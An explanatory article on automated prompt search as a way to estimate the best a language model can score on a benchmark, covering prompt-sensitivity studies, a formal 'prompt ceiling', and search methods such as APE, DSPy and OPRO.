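# Automated prompt search with a fixed budget as an estimate of the most a language model can do on a task

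## Why one prompt is not enough to measure a model

Automated prompt search with a fixed budget estimates the most a language model can do on a task. A language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text. Researchers usually measure a model with a benchmark, a set of questions with known answers, and they usually word the questions the same way for every model. But the same model may do better or worse with different wording. In prompt search, software tries many prompts on each model being tested (the subject model) without changing the model itself, and every model gets the same spending limit. The evaluator then reports how well the subject model does with the best prompt found, using questions that were not part of the search.

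### What a prompt contains and how a benchmark scores it

A prompt has up to four parts: a system message, an instruction, demonstrations and the question. The system message comes first and sets a role or standing rules. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a study of models on the American law-school admission test, compared prompts with and without a system message. In one condition, the system message gave the model the role of an LSAT instructor with a perfect score and a method to follow: identify the premises and the conclusion, give a reason for eliminating each wrong option, and confirm the choice. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, as this message does, is called chain-of-thought prompting.

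The other three parts appear in a sample prompt from HELM, a suite of benchmarks that Liang, Bommasani and colleagues introduced in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022). The prompt opens with the instruction, a line saying that the questions are multiple choice and about anatomy. Next is a demonstration, or worked example, which consists of a question about the pleura, four lettered options, and the answer, C. The last part is the question to be scored, on the term for the body's ability to maintain its normal state. The prompt ends with "Answer:", so the model only has to supply a letter. HELM normally includes five demonstrations, the same five for every question in a test.

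The evaluator marks each answer right or wrong, and the score is the share marked right. A program can do the marking by searching the model's output for the expected string. In log-likelihood scoring, the program instead ignores the written answer and counts the question as right if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option. More recently, evaluators have used a second language model to judge whether each answer agrees with the correct one.

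Tuning a prompt requires two separate sets of questions. A search starts from a seed prompt, often the benchmark's own instruction, and tries to improve it by running the subject model on the search set, which contains every example the search may use to revise prompts or choose among them. The held-out test set is used only to score the final prompt. If the two sets overlapped, the score would partly reflect how well the prompt happens to suit the questions used to select it.

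### How far wording and layout move a score

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the layout of prompts, keeping the instruction, the demonstrations and their order the same. Their grammar of prompt formats varies the capitalisation of labels such as "Passage" and "Answer", the punctuation after them, the spacing between fields and the numbering of options. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they drew ten formats at random and subtracted the accuracy of the worst format from that of the best. The median difference was 7.5 percentage points. On a fifth of the tasks it was at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting, and the largest difference, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. The differences persisted with larger models, more demonstrations and instruction tuning (further training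 to follow instructions).

GPT-3.5, tested on 320 formats per task, had a median spread of 6.4 points between its best and worst formats, and a maximum of 56. Testing more formats can only widen the spread, yet this median was lower than the other models' medians over ten formats. That suggests GPT-3.5 is less sensitive to format, though its spread was still large on at least one task. The choice of format can also change which model scores higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least two points under one format, a second format reversed the result by at least two points about 14% of the time.

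Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, tested how rewording a task's instructions changes a model's score. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrase the instructions for 25 tasks and removed the faulty paraphrases by hand. This left about 240 per task for LMentry, a benchmark of simple word puzzles, and about 175 for the harder tasks of BIG-bench Hard. They then ran up to 16 open models on 100 examples under every paraphrase. Small edits had large effects, sometimes in opposite directions for different models. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered one Flan-T5 model's score by an average of 28 points and raised a larger one's by 46. In a smaller test on OpenAI models, putting quotation marks around the two words in a question about which is longer raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's score from 4% to 70%.

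The ranking of models also changed with the paraphrase. Mizrahi and colleagues measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when every paraphrase puts the models in the same order and approaches 0 as the rankings become unrelated. It ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the LMentry tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on BIG-bench Hard. With 100 examples per paraphrase, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about five points, so chance explains some of the reordering among models with similar scores, but not a jump from 4% to 70%.

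### How much of this comes from the marking

The models in both studies date from 2023 or earlier. Later work finds that some newer models are less sensitive to the prompt, and that the earlier marking method produced part of the effect. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. Where possible, they marked the answers both with the usual automatic rule and with a language model as judge. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-9B scored between 25% and 90% under log-likelihood scoring, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The average rank correlation between templates for the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On the MATH benchmark, the automatic rule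 already recognises equivalent expressions, and both marking methods gave equally stable rankings.

The older figures are weaker evidence because Sclar and colleagues compared option probabilities in most of their results, and Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact string match on the BIG-bench tasks. The phrasing of the answer options also matters under log-likelihood scoring. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) tested four large open-weight models and reported that paraphrasing only the correct option inflated scores by 5 to 9 points.

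*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) documents a similar problem with written answers. Across 140 combinations of model, task and wrapper (the surrounding text that fixes the form of the answer), accuracy correlated at 0.825 with the share of answers that the scoring program could read. When the wrapper required JSON, a structured data format, 85% of the outputs from Microsoft's Phi-4 began with the markup that sets off a block of code. The program could read 2.8% of the outputs, and accuracy was 0.7%. Qwen-2.5-72B's results hardly changed from one wrapper to the next. An evaluator could raise Phi-4's score by using a more tolerant program, and a prompt search could raise it by finding an instruction that keeps the markup out. In either case, much of the gain might come from answers that were already correct.

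Models remain somewhat sensitive to prompt wording even when answers are marked better. Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The verdict was the same under every template for 73% of the questions, but for only 52% of those from GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. They take this as evidence that templates have minimal impact. The other 27% still matter to someone planning a search, because on those questions some wording turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. Total accuracy presumably held steady because the gains and losses cancelled, and it is unclear whether any single prompt could keep the gains without the losses. The 12 templates also only rephrase a request, whereas a search may add advice, a procedure or new demonstrations.

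There is less evidence for the most capable commercial models. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that frontier models show prompt sensitivity "qualitatively similar" to that of smaller open-weight models, and disputes the idea that scale eliminates it. Together with the near-constant scores of Qwen-2.5-72B, this suggests that evaluators have to measure sensitivity separately for each model and each scoring method. They can't safely assume either the 76-point gap from 2023 or the half-point deviation from 2025.

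### The case for a single shared prompt

Liang and colleagues knew that wording mattered but chose not to tune prompts for HELM. They wanted to evaluate the language model rather than a system built around it for one task, so they had to prompt every model in the same way. Consistent evaluation was needed because developers had tested their models on such different data that some prominent models had no dataset in common. Liang and colleagues also regard prompts as "user behavior", something that people bring to a model, and they want similar prompting to work well on all models. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) quotes their hope of steering development "towards generic language interfaces" that do not require "model-specific incantations".

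Testing with a single plain prompt has several advantages. Most people type a plain request without tuning it, so a score under a plain prompt describes the results they will get. Tuned prompts would hide the difference between a model that handles ordinary requests well and one that needs careful wording, and developers would have less reason to close that gap. Using a shared prompt also costs little, lets other laboratories repeat the test exactly, and prevents anyone from improving their ranking by spending more on wording.

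*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM) shows that the same prompt can help one model and hurt another. One change of format raised an Anthropic model's score on a question-answering test to 67.3% and lowered that of BLOOM, an open model, from around 60% to 8.5%. How the multiple-choice options were presented had a comparable effect on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. When the evaluator presented each option separately and adjusted the probabilities for how likely each option was on its own, Meta's OPT scored 58.6% and the Anthropic model 55.8%. When all the options appeared together, OPT scored 30.9% and the Anthropic model 69.6%. If each model gets the presentation that suits it best, the Anthropic model leads by 11 points, a gap that neither shared setting shows. HELM leaves open "the sense in which uniform standardization is fair".

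### Average, worst and best

Whether to tune the prompt depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Testing a model with many prompts for the same task gives an average, a worst and a best score. The average shows how well the model does when many people word the request in their own ways, and Mizrahi and colleagues recommend it to developers who publish results for a new model. The worst score matters for a consumer product whose users know nothing about prompting. The best score matters to a company that can carefully choose one fixed prompt to build into an application, and to anyone who wants to know whether a model has an ability at all.

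A model's score with its best prompt can be far higher than its average across prompts. Mizrahi and colleagues compared 16 models on LMentry's rhyming task using paraphrases of the prompt. When they scored each model on its best paraphrase, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for first at 74%. Averaged over all paraphrases, the two models scored 17% and 15%.

Running hundreds of prompts on every example costs a great deal, and Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, offer a way to estimate the whole spread from a few runs. Their method, PromptEval, starts from a given pool of templates. Picture a grid with one row for each template and one column for each example, in which a cell holds 1 if the model answers that example correctly under that template and 0 if it does not. A template's score is the average of its row. PromptEval runs the model on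 a small share of the cells, balanced across rows and columns, and fits to the results a formula from educational testing:

$$P(Y_{ij}=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}}$$

Here $Y_{ij}$ is the cell for template $i$ and example $j$, $\theta_i$ is how well the template works, and $\beta_j$ is how hard the example is. The fitted formula gives a probability for every empty cell. The average of each row is then an estimate of that template's score, and the sorted averages give the distribution of scores. In the fuller versions, $\theta_i$ depends on features of the template's text, so results for one template also inform the estimates for similar ones.

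An evaluator can choose whichever figure suits the purpose from the distribution of scores across prompts. Polo and colleagues treat the median as typical performance, the 5% quantile as what a user unfamiliar with prompting may get, and the 95% quantile as what an expert prompt engineer could achieve. In a pool of 100 templates, the 95% quantile is the score of the sixth best. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, PromptEval estimated such quantiles over 100 templates with about the same evaluation budget as two ordinary single-prompt runs. Quantiles at the extremes, including the top end, usually take more runs to estimate than the few needed for the middle.

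In their MMLU data from 15 open models, the best and worst templates were around 10 points apart within a single subject for most models. Averaged over all subjects, the spread was fairly small, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct ranked first with every template. The objection to using a single prompt is therefore weaker when measuring a model's average over many tasks than when measuring its performance on one.

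Prompt search estimates only the prompt ceiling, the highest expected score that any single permitted prompt would give the model. PromptEval can help find the best template in a fixed pool, but a search that writes new prompts based on earlier results may find a better one outside it. Mizrahi and colleagues ran a simple fixed-pool search on four OpenAI models. They tested every paraphrase on ten examples, the best 100 on ten more, and the best ten on the remaining examples. For text-davinci-002, the search found paraphrases with accuracy above 90% on eight of ten tasks. They advise developers who pick a prompt by its maximum score to confirm the choice on new examples.

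The score from a prompt search does not measure a model's average or worst case, and a model with a high score may still fail most users. The score also does not show why a prompt improved the result. *The Wording Effect* (2026) points out that optimisation methods look for a better prompt without isolating which property of the wording mattered.

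## What the search estimates, and over which prompts

The quantity behind a searched score needs an exact definition, because small changes to the definition can change the number a great deal. Let $M$ be the subject model, and let the task be a distribution $D$ of questions $x$ with correct answers $y$. A benchmark is a sample from $D$. The scoring rule $s$ gives 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. The value of a prompt $p$ is its expected score:

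$$V(p)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[s(M(p,x),y)\big]$$

Here $M(p,x)$ is the model's output for question $x$ under prompt $p$. If the model picks its words partly at random, the expectation averages over that randomness too. The prompt ceiling is the supremum of $V$ over the prompt space $\mathcal{P}$, meaning the smallest number that no permitted prompt exceeds:

$$C(\mathcal{P})=\sup_{p\in\mathcal{P}}V(p)$$

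If the evaluator limits the length of text prompts, the number of possible prompts is finite, and at least one of them reaches the ceiling. Everything except the prompt stays fixed, including the scoring rule, sampling settings and maximum output length. A more tolerant scoring program, such as the one that would have helped Phi-4, can therefore raise the ceiling even if the model doesn't change.

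### Why the searched score estimates the ceiling from below

A search returns some prompt $\hat p$ from the space. By the definition of a supremum, $V(\hat p)\le C(\mathcal{P})$. The evaluator can't observe $V(\hat p)$ directly and estimates it from the share of held-out questions that the model answers correctly. Call that share $\hat S$. Because the search never saw those questions, the estimate has no systematic error, and

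$$\mathbb{E}[\hat S]=\mathbb{E}[V(\hat p)]\le C(\mathcal{P})$$

On average, the searched score is too low by the gap between the best prompt and the one the search found. A single result can still exceed the ceiling by chance. With a true score of 60% and 446 test questions, the standard error is about 2.3 points.

The size of the shortfall is normally unknown, because measuring it would require finding the best prompt. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case of it in a reasonable time. (A "hard prompt" is a prompt made of ordinary text.) Even deciding whether some prompt of limited length reaches a given level of performance is NP-complete, and it remains so when the task is a single question. The proof builds a transformer, the type of network behind most language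 models, in which finding a good prompt amounts to solving a logic puzzle known to be hard. The result concerns the worst case, so finding a nearly optimal prompt for a particular commercial model may be easy, but no general method can guarantee it.

People often call the result of a search an "upper bound" on performance. They mean that it estimates how well the model does under favourable prompting, so it should be higher than the score from a typical prompt. A strict upper bound cannot be exceeded, but a better search may well exceed the searched score. The prompt ceiling is a strict upper bound, but only on the scores of single prompts in the chosen space. It doesn't limit what the model can do with tools, with several attempts at each question or after further training. From here on, "upper bound" has only the strict sense, and "best-case estimate" replaces the loose one.

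The first version of *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* is an example of the loose usage. It combined HELM with DSPy, a Stanford software framework that includes several prompt optimizers, and defined a model's ceiling as the maximum achievable by changing the prompt. But the "ceiling" in its tables was the best test score among five prompting methods. That score can be too low because five methods cover very little of the prompt space, and the paper acknowledged that other frameworks "could yield higher ceilings". It can also be too high because choosing the best method by its test score adds selection bias. If five prompts had the same true score and independent errors with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, the best score would be about 2.7 points too high on average. The real bias should be smaller because all five methods faced the same questions, so their errors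 are partly correlated.

The current version refers to the "best-performing prompt" among the methods tested, and mainly claims that "prompt choice can materially impact leaderboards". That claim is easier to support because it requires only that different prompts give different results, not that any of them comes near the best possible prompt.

### One prompt for every question

The ceiling requires one prompt to serve the whole task. A different quantity, the per-item maximum, lets every question have its own best prompt:

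$$U(\mathcal{P})=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}}s(M(p,x),y)\Big]\ge C(\mathcal{P})$$

The per-item maximum can be far higher than the ceiling. Suppose a model knows nothing about a subject, and each of ten prompts leads it to guess independently among four options. Every prompt has an expected score of 25%, so the ceiling is 25%. The chance that all ten guesses miss on a given question is $0.75^{10}$, or about 5.6%, so the per-item maximum is $1-0.75^{10}$, or about 94%. Nobody could achieve that score in practice, because picking the right prompt for each question would require knowing the answer.

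In the same example, an evaluator who keeps to one prompt can still make a milder error. On 100 questions, the luckiest of the ten prompts would score about 32%, and reporting that figure would credit the model with some knowledge of the subject. On new questions, the same prompt would fall back to 25%. A held-out test set removes this error, but it can't fix a per-item maximum, which measures a different quantity even with unlimited data.

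Real models don't guess independently under each prompt, but a per-item maximum is still higher than the ceiling. In Hua and colleagues' hand-marked sample, the verdict on some questions changed with the template. A per-item maximum would count all of those questions as correct, while the ceiling counts only the ones answered correctly under the single template that scores highest on the whole sample.

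Between these two quantities lie cases in which the evaluator divides the task and searches for one prompt per part. If part $k$ holds a share $w_k$ of the questions and has its own ceiling $C_k$, then

$$C(\mathcal{P})\le\sum_k w_k\,C_k(\mathcal{P})\le U(\mathcal{P})$$

How the questions are divided probably matters on MMLU, where Polo and colleagues found that scores differed much more between templates within single subjects than on the overall average. An evaluator who searched separately for each subject could therefore report a higher total than one who searched once for all of MMLU, even with the same model and permitted prompts. Scores from two searches are comparable only if both divided the questions in the same way.

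Requiring a single prompt also constrains the search less as prompts get longer. If one instruction works for algebra and another for geometry, a longer prompt can contain both, with a rule for when to apply each. At the extreme, the prompt has a separate entry for every question, and its score can approach the per-item maximum. Evaluators who want the single-prompt rule to remain a meaningful constraint therefore have to limit what the prompt may contain.

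### How the ceiling depends on the prompt space

Allowing more prompts can raise the ceiling but cannot lower it, so if every prompt in space $\mathcal{P}_1$ also belongs to space $\mathcal{P}_2$, then $C(\mathcal{P}_1)\le C(\mathcal{P}_2)$. A model's prompt ceiling on a task therefore depends on the prompt space, and a reported figure means little unless the evaluator states that space.

Paraphrases of the benchmark's instruction form one of the narrowest useful search spaces, because they change the wording of the request but not its content. Free-form instructions can also include advice, warnings, a role for the model or a procedure to follow.

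Chain-of-thought prompting often brings a much larger change, because the model produces more text before answering. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts* (Battle and Gollapudi, 2024) tested 60 system messages on questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with and without a request for reasoning. All the prompts contained four demonstrations. On 100 questions, Llama2-70B's best score across the 60 messages was 18% without reasoning and 70% with it. The best score rose from 8% to 49% for Llama2-13B and from 11% to 44% for Mistral-7B. These maxima were selected on the test questions themselves, so each is slightly too high, but selection among 60 similar messages can't explain gaps of this size. An evaluator who searched only over wording, without allowing reasoning, would have estimated Llama2-70B's maximum score to be near 18%.

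A search space that includes demonstrations must also specify how many a prompt may hold and where they come from. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* allows at most three. Long prompts can also include domain facts. In MedCalc-Bench, one of the benchmarks in that study, the model has to compute a medical value from a patient's notes. A prompt could list the relevant formulas, and the score would no longer depend on whether the model remembers them.

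A longer length limit raises the ceiling only if some long prompt does better than every shorter one. Yu and colleagues prove that very long prompts eventually become harmful. As the prompt grows, the question makes up a shrinking part of the input and has less influence on the output. When the prompt is long enough compared with the answer, the model gives nearly the same answer to all questions that have the same length and the same last token (a token is a word or piece of a word). The influence of a very short prompt fades over the course of a long answer, so the average fit to the later parts hardly improves. Neither theorem gives a usable length for an actual product, because the thresholds depend on the particular transformer. Raising the limit can't lower the ceiling, since the short prompts remain available, but a search that favours long prompts may return a worse prompt.

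The widest search space in common use includes prompts that are not text. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called a vector. Soft prompting adjusts these vectors directly until the model performs well. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, compared soft and ordinary prompts in a setting small enough to test every ordinary prompt of a given length. They trained small networks to predict sequences of coin flips, each from a coin with its own random bias. They then looked for a six-symbol prefix that would prepare the network for a coin that lands on a given side 20% of the time. With two possible symbols, there are only 64 such prefixes. The best of them fell short of optimal prediction, but six tuned vectors achieved it.

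A short calculation shows why the ordinary prefixes fail. After seeing $k$ heads in $L$ flips, the ideal predictor for coins of unknown bias gives heads a probability of

$$\frac{k+1}{L+2}$$

A prefix of six flips gives a prediction of 25% if it contains one head and 12.5% if it contains none. It can't give 20%, and the prediction keeps shifting as new flips arrive. A prefix of 98 flips with 19 heads would give exactly 20%, and later flips would barely change it. The best result an ordinary prompt can achieve therefore rises with the permitted length. At a length of six, the vectors can put the network into internal states that no sequence of ordinary symbols produces.

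Genewein and colleagues also found that soft prompts, made of tuned vectors, could make an untrained transformer predict the flips well. A high score under a soft prompt is therefore weak evidence that the network learned the task in training. For this reason, and because most users of commercial models can only send text, "prompt ceiling" refers to text prompts from here on unless stated otherwise.

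### Answer keys, taught procedures and eccentric prompts

The definition ranks prompts only by $V(p)$, whatever they contain, so some prompts with high values seem to defeat the purpose of a test. The clearest example is a prompt that lists the answers. If the task consists only of a fixed set of published questions and the length limit is high enough to fit the answers, any model that can look up an entry in a list has a ceiling near 100%.

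Yu and colleagues prove an extreme version of this. They show that, for a known set of questions, none of which is the opening of another, there is a transformer that can be prompted to give any chosen set of answers up to some maximum length. Its designer needs to know the questions but not the answers. Such a transformer would score almost perfectly against either the correct answers or a list of false ones, depending on the prompt. Both scores would reflect the content of the prompt and the transformer's ability to look things up.

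An answer key in the prompt is far less useful when the task is defined as a distribution of questions, most of which nobody has written yet. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) shows that the number of input-output pairs a transformer can reliably learn from a tuned prompt grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. A key of a given length may therefore cover a benchmark of a few hundred questions that the search has seen, but it can't cover an unlimited supply of new ones.

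Yu and colleagues also calculated how large a set of examples must be before success on that set implies success on the task as a whole. With $N$ examples, a vocabulary of $T$ tokens and prompts of at most $L$ tokens, the two success rates differ for every such prompt by no more than

$$\frac{\sqrt{8L\ln(T+1)}+\sqrt{0.5\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt{N}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. (They count a success when the model gives the correct answer a high enough probability.) The required number of examples grows in proportion to the length of the prompt, and they prove that, apart from minor factors, no weaker requirement would be enough for all transformers and tasks. The formula is very cautious. For prompts of up to 100 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000, a gap of five points and 95% confidence, it requires about 3.8 million examples. It has to cover the worst prompt that any search could pick.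 An evaluator who has already settled on one prompt needs fewer than 400 new questions to measure its score to within five points at the same confidence.

A prompt that contains no answers can still supply the ability being measured, because it can teach the model a procedure. *Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proved that a single fixed transformer can compute every computable function, given the right prompt. The prompt spells out a program with a few instructions: move left or right along one of two tapes, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction depending on the current symbol, or stop. The transformer carries out the program and records each step in its chain of thought. The result depends on those written steps, because earlier work showed that transformers that answer immediately cannot compute some simple functions, such as whether a string contains an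 even or odd number of 1s.

The program is finite but works for infinitely many inputs, so it is not just a list of answers. Yet everything specific to the task comes from the prompt, and the transformer contributes only the ability to follow instructions. If the evaluator sets no limit on prompt length or written reasoning, this transformer has a ceiling of 100% on every task that a computer program could solve. A search without those limits would not distinguish a task the transformer has already learned from one that the prompt explains in full.

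Qiu and colleagues designed their transformer by hand and assumed exact arithmetic, so the theorem does not apply directly to trained models. Yu and colleagues prove a limit that seems to contradict it. For some sets of questions, no transformer can produce every possible set of answers to a given standard if the prompt's length grows only polynomially with the length of the answers. They explain that the settings differ, because the positive results rely on transformers built for the purpose, on soft prompts, or often on both. Trained models probably lie between these results, since they can follow some new procedures, but less reliably than a machine designed to execute programs.

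Eccentric prompts raise the opposite question, because they appear to contain nothing relevant to the task. The best-known example comes from Battle and Gollapudi, who used DSPy to have each of three models optimize its own prompt. For Llama2-70B, the highest-scoring prompt from a search on 50 questions cast the model as a starship crew plotting a course through turbulence to the source of an anomaly, and began each answer as an entry in a captain's log. Battle and Gollapudi concluded that an apparent liking for Star Trek can improve the model's mathematical reasoning.

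Their own figures don't support that conclusion. The Star Trek prompt scored 66% on the 50 questions used to choose it and 52% on 50 others. With no system message, the model scored 60% on those other questions, so the prompt did worse by four questions, a difference well within chance. In the wider comparison, too, each kind of prompt did better on the questions used to select it. In all 12 combinations of model and sample size, the optimized prompts beat the best hand-written ones on the questions used for optimization. On the evaluation questions, which Battle and Gollapudi had used to rank the hand-written prompts, the hand-written ones won 11 times and tied once.

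An odd prompt that kept its advantage on new questions would count towards the ceiling. It might even be unusually good evidence about the model, because a story about a starship contains no arithmetic, so the improvement would have to come from something the model could already do. An evaluator who cares only about prompts that a person might plausibly write can exclude odd ones from the search space, but this lowers the ceiling. The evaluator should also decide whether a prompt may supply the opening words of the answer, as the captain's log did, because many ordinary users cannot do that.

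### When a prompt reveals an ability and when it supplies one

A prompt reveals an ability when it only brings into use knowledge already in the model's weights, and supplies an ability when it contains the knowledge needed for the task. "Work through the problem before answering" is at the revealing end of this scale, and an answer key is at the supplying end. Both raise $V(p)$, so they can't be distinguished by score.

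Genewein and colleagues make the distinction precise by treating a trained model as a predictor that assigns each possible task a probability based on how often it occurred in training. The prompt is evidence about which task the model has been given. If the task had a non-zero probability in training, some sufficiently long prompt will identify it for an ideal predictor, which will then perform nearly optimally. Such a prompt selects an ability the model already has. If the task requires behaviour unlike anything in training, the model has no such ability to select, and changing the weights may be the only remedy.

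The theory also shows that a model can have all the parts of an ability that no prompt can elicit. Genewein and colleagues used a target that was equally likely to be a coin landing heads 20% of the time or one landing heads 80% of the time. The networks' training had included both kinds of coin. But a prompt works by concentrating probability around one bias, so no prefix could make the network assign probability to exactly these two biases and none in between. Even soft prompts failed to produce optimal predictions, while training the weights succeeded. The most a model can do with any prompt, including soft prompts, can therefore be less than what it could do after light retraining.

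With coin flips, it is easy to tell which tasks are new. But nobody has a full list of the tasks in a large language model's training data, and Genewein and colleagues concede that it may be hard to say what is substantially new for such a model. A model that has read many programs may follow the steps of an unfamiliar algorithm by combining skills it already has. In that case the prompt supplies the algorithm and reveals the model's existing skill at executing it.

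*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) tries to distinguish two effects of fine-tuning (further training on examples) by the amount of information each requires. Bringing out a latent ability may take very little data, whereas teaching a new one requires adding structure that the model lacked. The same reasoning can be applied loosely to prompts. "Think step by step" is far too short to contain the answers to a thousand varied problems, while a 5,000-word manual could hold much of what the task requires. Length is only a rough guide, though, because a short formula can be the one thing the model was missing.

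*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (Gong and Wen, 2026) examines the prompts that optimizers write. Gong and Wen collected prompts from three optimization frameworks, DSPy, TextGrad and GEPA, run with five models that included GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1. The 11 benchmarks covered commonsense, mathematical, logical, sequential and multi-hop reasoning (questions that need several linked facts). They compared each prompt with its next revision and recorded the change in accuracy. The main analysis used 2,095 such pairs from DSPy. GPT-4o rated every prompt on 12 features, such as clarity and encouragement to monitor one's own reasoning, and a separate program searched the inserted text for certain kinds of phrase. Gong and Wen then weighted the pairs to offset differences in the earlier prompts, such as their length.

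Four associations between the type of edit and the change in accuracy remained statistically significant after correction for testing many combinations at once. On sequential tasks, accuracy changes were 6.2 points better for edits that encouraged the model to monitor its reasoning than for other edits, and 6.0 points worse for edits that added irrelevant or redundant material. On mathematical tasks, changes were 10.3 points worse for edits with reminders such as "make sure to". On logical tasks, they were 8.3 points worse for edits that asked for brevity or simplicity, perhaps because these requests cut short the reasoning.

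None of these edits adds facts about the task, so any change in performance comes from how the model uses the information it already has. To that extent, the study is consistent with the view that optimizers often reveal abilities or interfere with them. But the evidence is limited, because optimizers usually change several things at once and may add reminders precisely when a prompt is already doing badly. Most of the mathematical effect comes from one of the two datasets, MultiArith. The models already answered about 97% of the mathematical questions correctly before optimization, which left more room to fall than to rise. Gong and Wen acknowledge that the sequential evidence comes from a single dataset. Their phrase categories also don't include added facts or formulas, so the study can't show how often optimizers supply knowledge.

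Demonstrations are harder to classify. Gong and Wen cite earlier work in which demonstrations helped mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of input and the format, and less by pairing each input with its correct answer. When that is the case, demonstrations mostly reveal what the model can already do. But a demonstration of a medical calculation may also contain a formula that the model doesn't know. An evaluator could test for this by replacing the demonstration with one in the same format that uses a different formula. If accuracy on the original kind of question then falls sharply, the first demonstration was probably supplying the formula, although the replacement might also cause some of the drop by misleading the model.

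Whether the formula came from the weights or from the prompt matters little to a company that plans to ship the optimized prompt with its product, but it does matter to someone who wants to know what the model learned in training. That person should keep domain facts out of the prompt space, or run one search with them and one without and report both scores.

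## How automated prompt search works

Prompt search can't test every prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ prompts of exactly 100 tokens, and a typical search tries between a few dozen and a few hundred. *A Systematic Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization Techniques* (Ramnath, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that most published methods share. The search starts from one or more seed prompts and generates new candidates. It runs the subject model with each candidate on examples from the search set, scores the outputs and keeps the most promising prompts. It then generates more candidates and repeats the process until it reaches a fixed number of rounds or the scores stop improving. Finally, it returns the prompt with the highest score on the search set.

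Many methods split the search set in two, using one part to write prompts and the other to choose among them. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, every search started from HELM's instruction, took its demonstrations from one part of the training data and scored candidates on another part. The searches did not use HELM's test questions.

The methods differ mainly in how they propose candidate prompts and how they use the scores. Most only need to send text to the subject model and read its reply, so they also work on commercial models whose weights are secret.

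### Generating many prompts and keeping the best

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), one of the earliest methods to use a language model for the whole prompt search. APE changes only the instruction. It shows the optimizer model a few solved examples, five in the main experiments, and prompts it for the instruction that would lead to those answers. Repeated sampling gives a pool of instructions, 50 by default. APE runs the subject model with each one on a small random part of the search set, drops those that score low, and tests the rest on new examples until only a few remain. It then scores these on the whole search set and returns the best, without showing the optimizer model the scores from any round.

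Zhou and colleagues tested APE on 24 short language tasks, with an InstructGPT model from OpenAI as both optimizer and subject. The average score over the middle half of the tasks was 0.810 with APE's instructions and 0.749 with instructions written by people. Accuracy rose as the pool grew from 4 to 128 candidates, but the gains got smaller. They also tried repeated rounds, in which the optimizer wrote variations on the best instructions so far. The pool as a whole improved for about three rounds, but the top instruction tended to stay the same, so they kept the single pass as the default.

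A prompt search follows its scoring rule literally. In one experiment on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, some of the instructions that APE found achieved very high truthfulness by leading the model to answer "No comment". Those answers were true but gave little information, so the high score was a poor guide to what the model knows.

The simplest way to search over demonstrations is random search, which *DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2024) combines with bootstrapping. In bootstrapping, the software runs the subject model on training questions and keeps the attempts that end in a correct answer. Each of these, with any reasoning the model wrote, becomes a possible demonstration. The search then draws sets of demonstrations at random, scores each set on separate examples and returns the best. It does not change the instruction or the wording of the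 demonstrations, and the scores do not affect later draws.

Random search is still a strong baseline. Khattab and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to reason before answering GSM8K's school mathematics problems. It scored 72.9% on the test set with bootstrapped demonstrations and 72.4% with demonstrations whose reasoning was written by people. The bootstrapped version had scored 80.3% on the 300 questions used to choose the demonstrations, so only the test figures give a fair comparison.

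Bootstrapping can also widen the prompt space unintentionally. Khattab and colleagues ran another version that asked GPT-3.5 for an answer without requesting reasoning. It scored 25.2% on the test set with no demonstrations and 61.7% after two rounds of bootstrapping. They then found reasoning in the answer field of the demonstrations. The search had kept those attempts because the final number was right. An evaluator who wants to measure a model without written reasoning therefore has to check the demonstrations as well as the instruction.

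### Showing the optimizer model its earlier scores

In *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), Yang, Wang and colleagues introduced OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), which uses the scores of earlier instructions to propose new ones. Like APE, it changes only the instruction. In each round, the optimizer model receives a meta-prompt, which is a prompt about how to write prompts. The meta-prompt lists earlier instructions from worst to best with their accuracy on the search set, gives a few examples of the task, and asks for a better instruction. The optimizer model writes up to eight new instructions, and OPRO runs the subject model with each of them and adds the results to the list. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024), a replication with Llama 2 models and Gemini-Pro, ran this loop for 100 rounds and scored each round's prompts on 3.5% of GSM8K's training questions.

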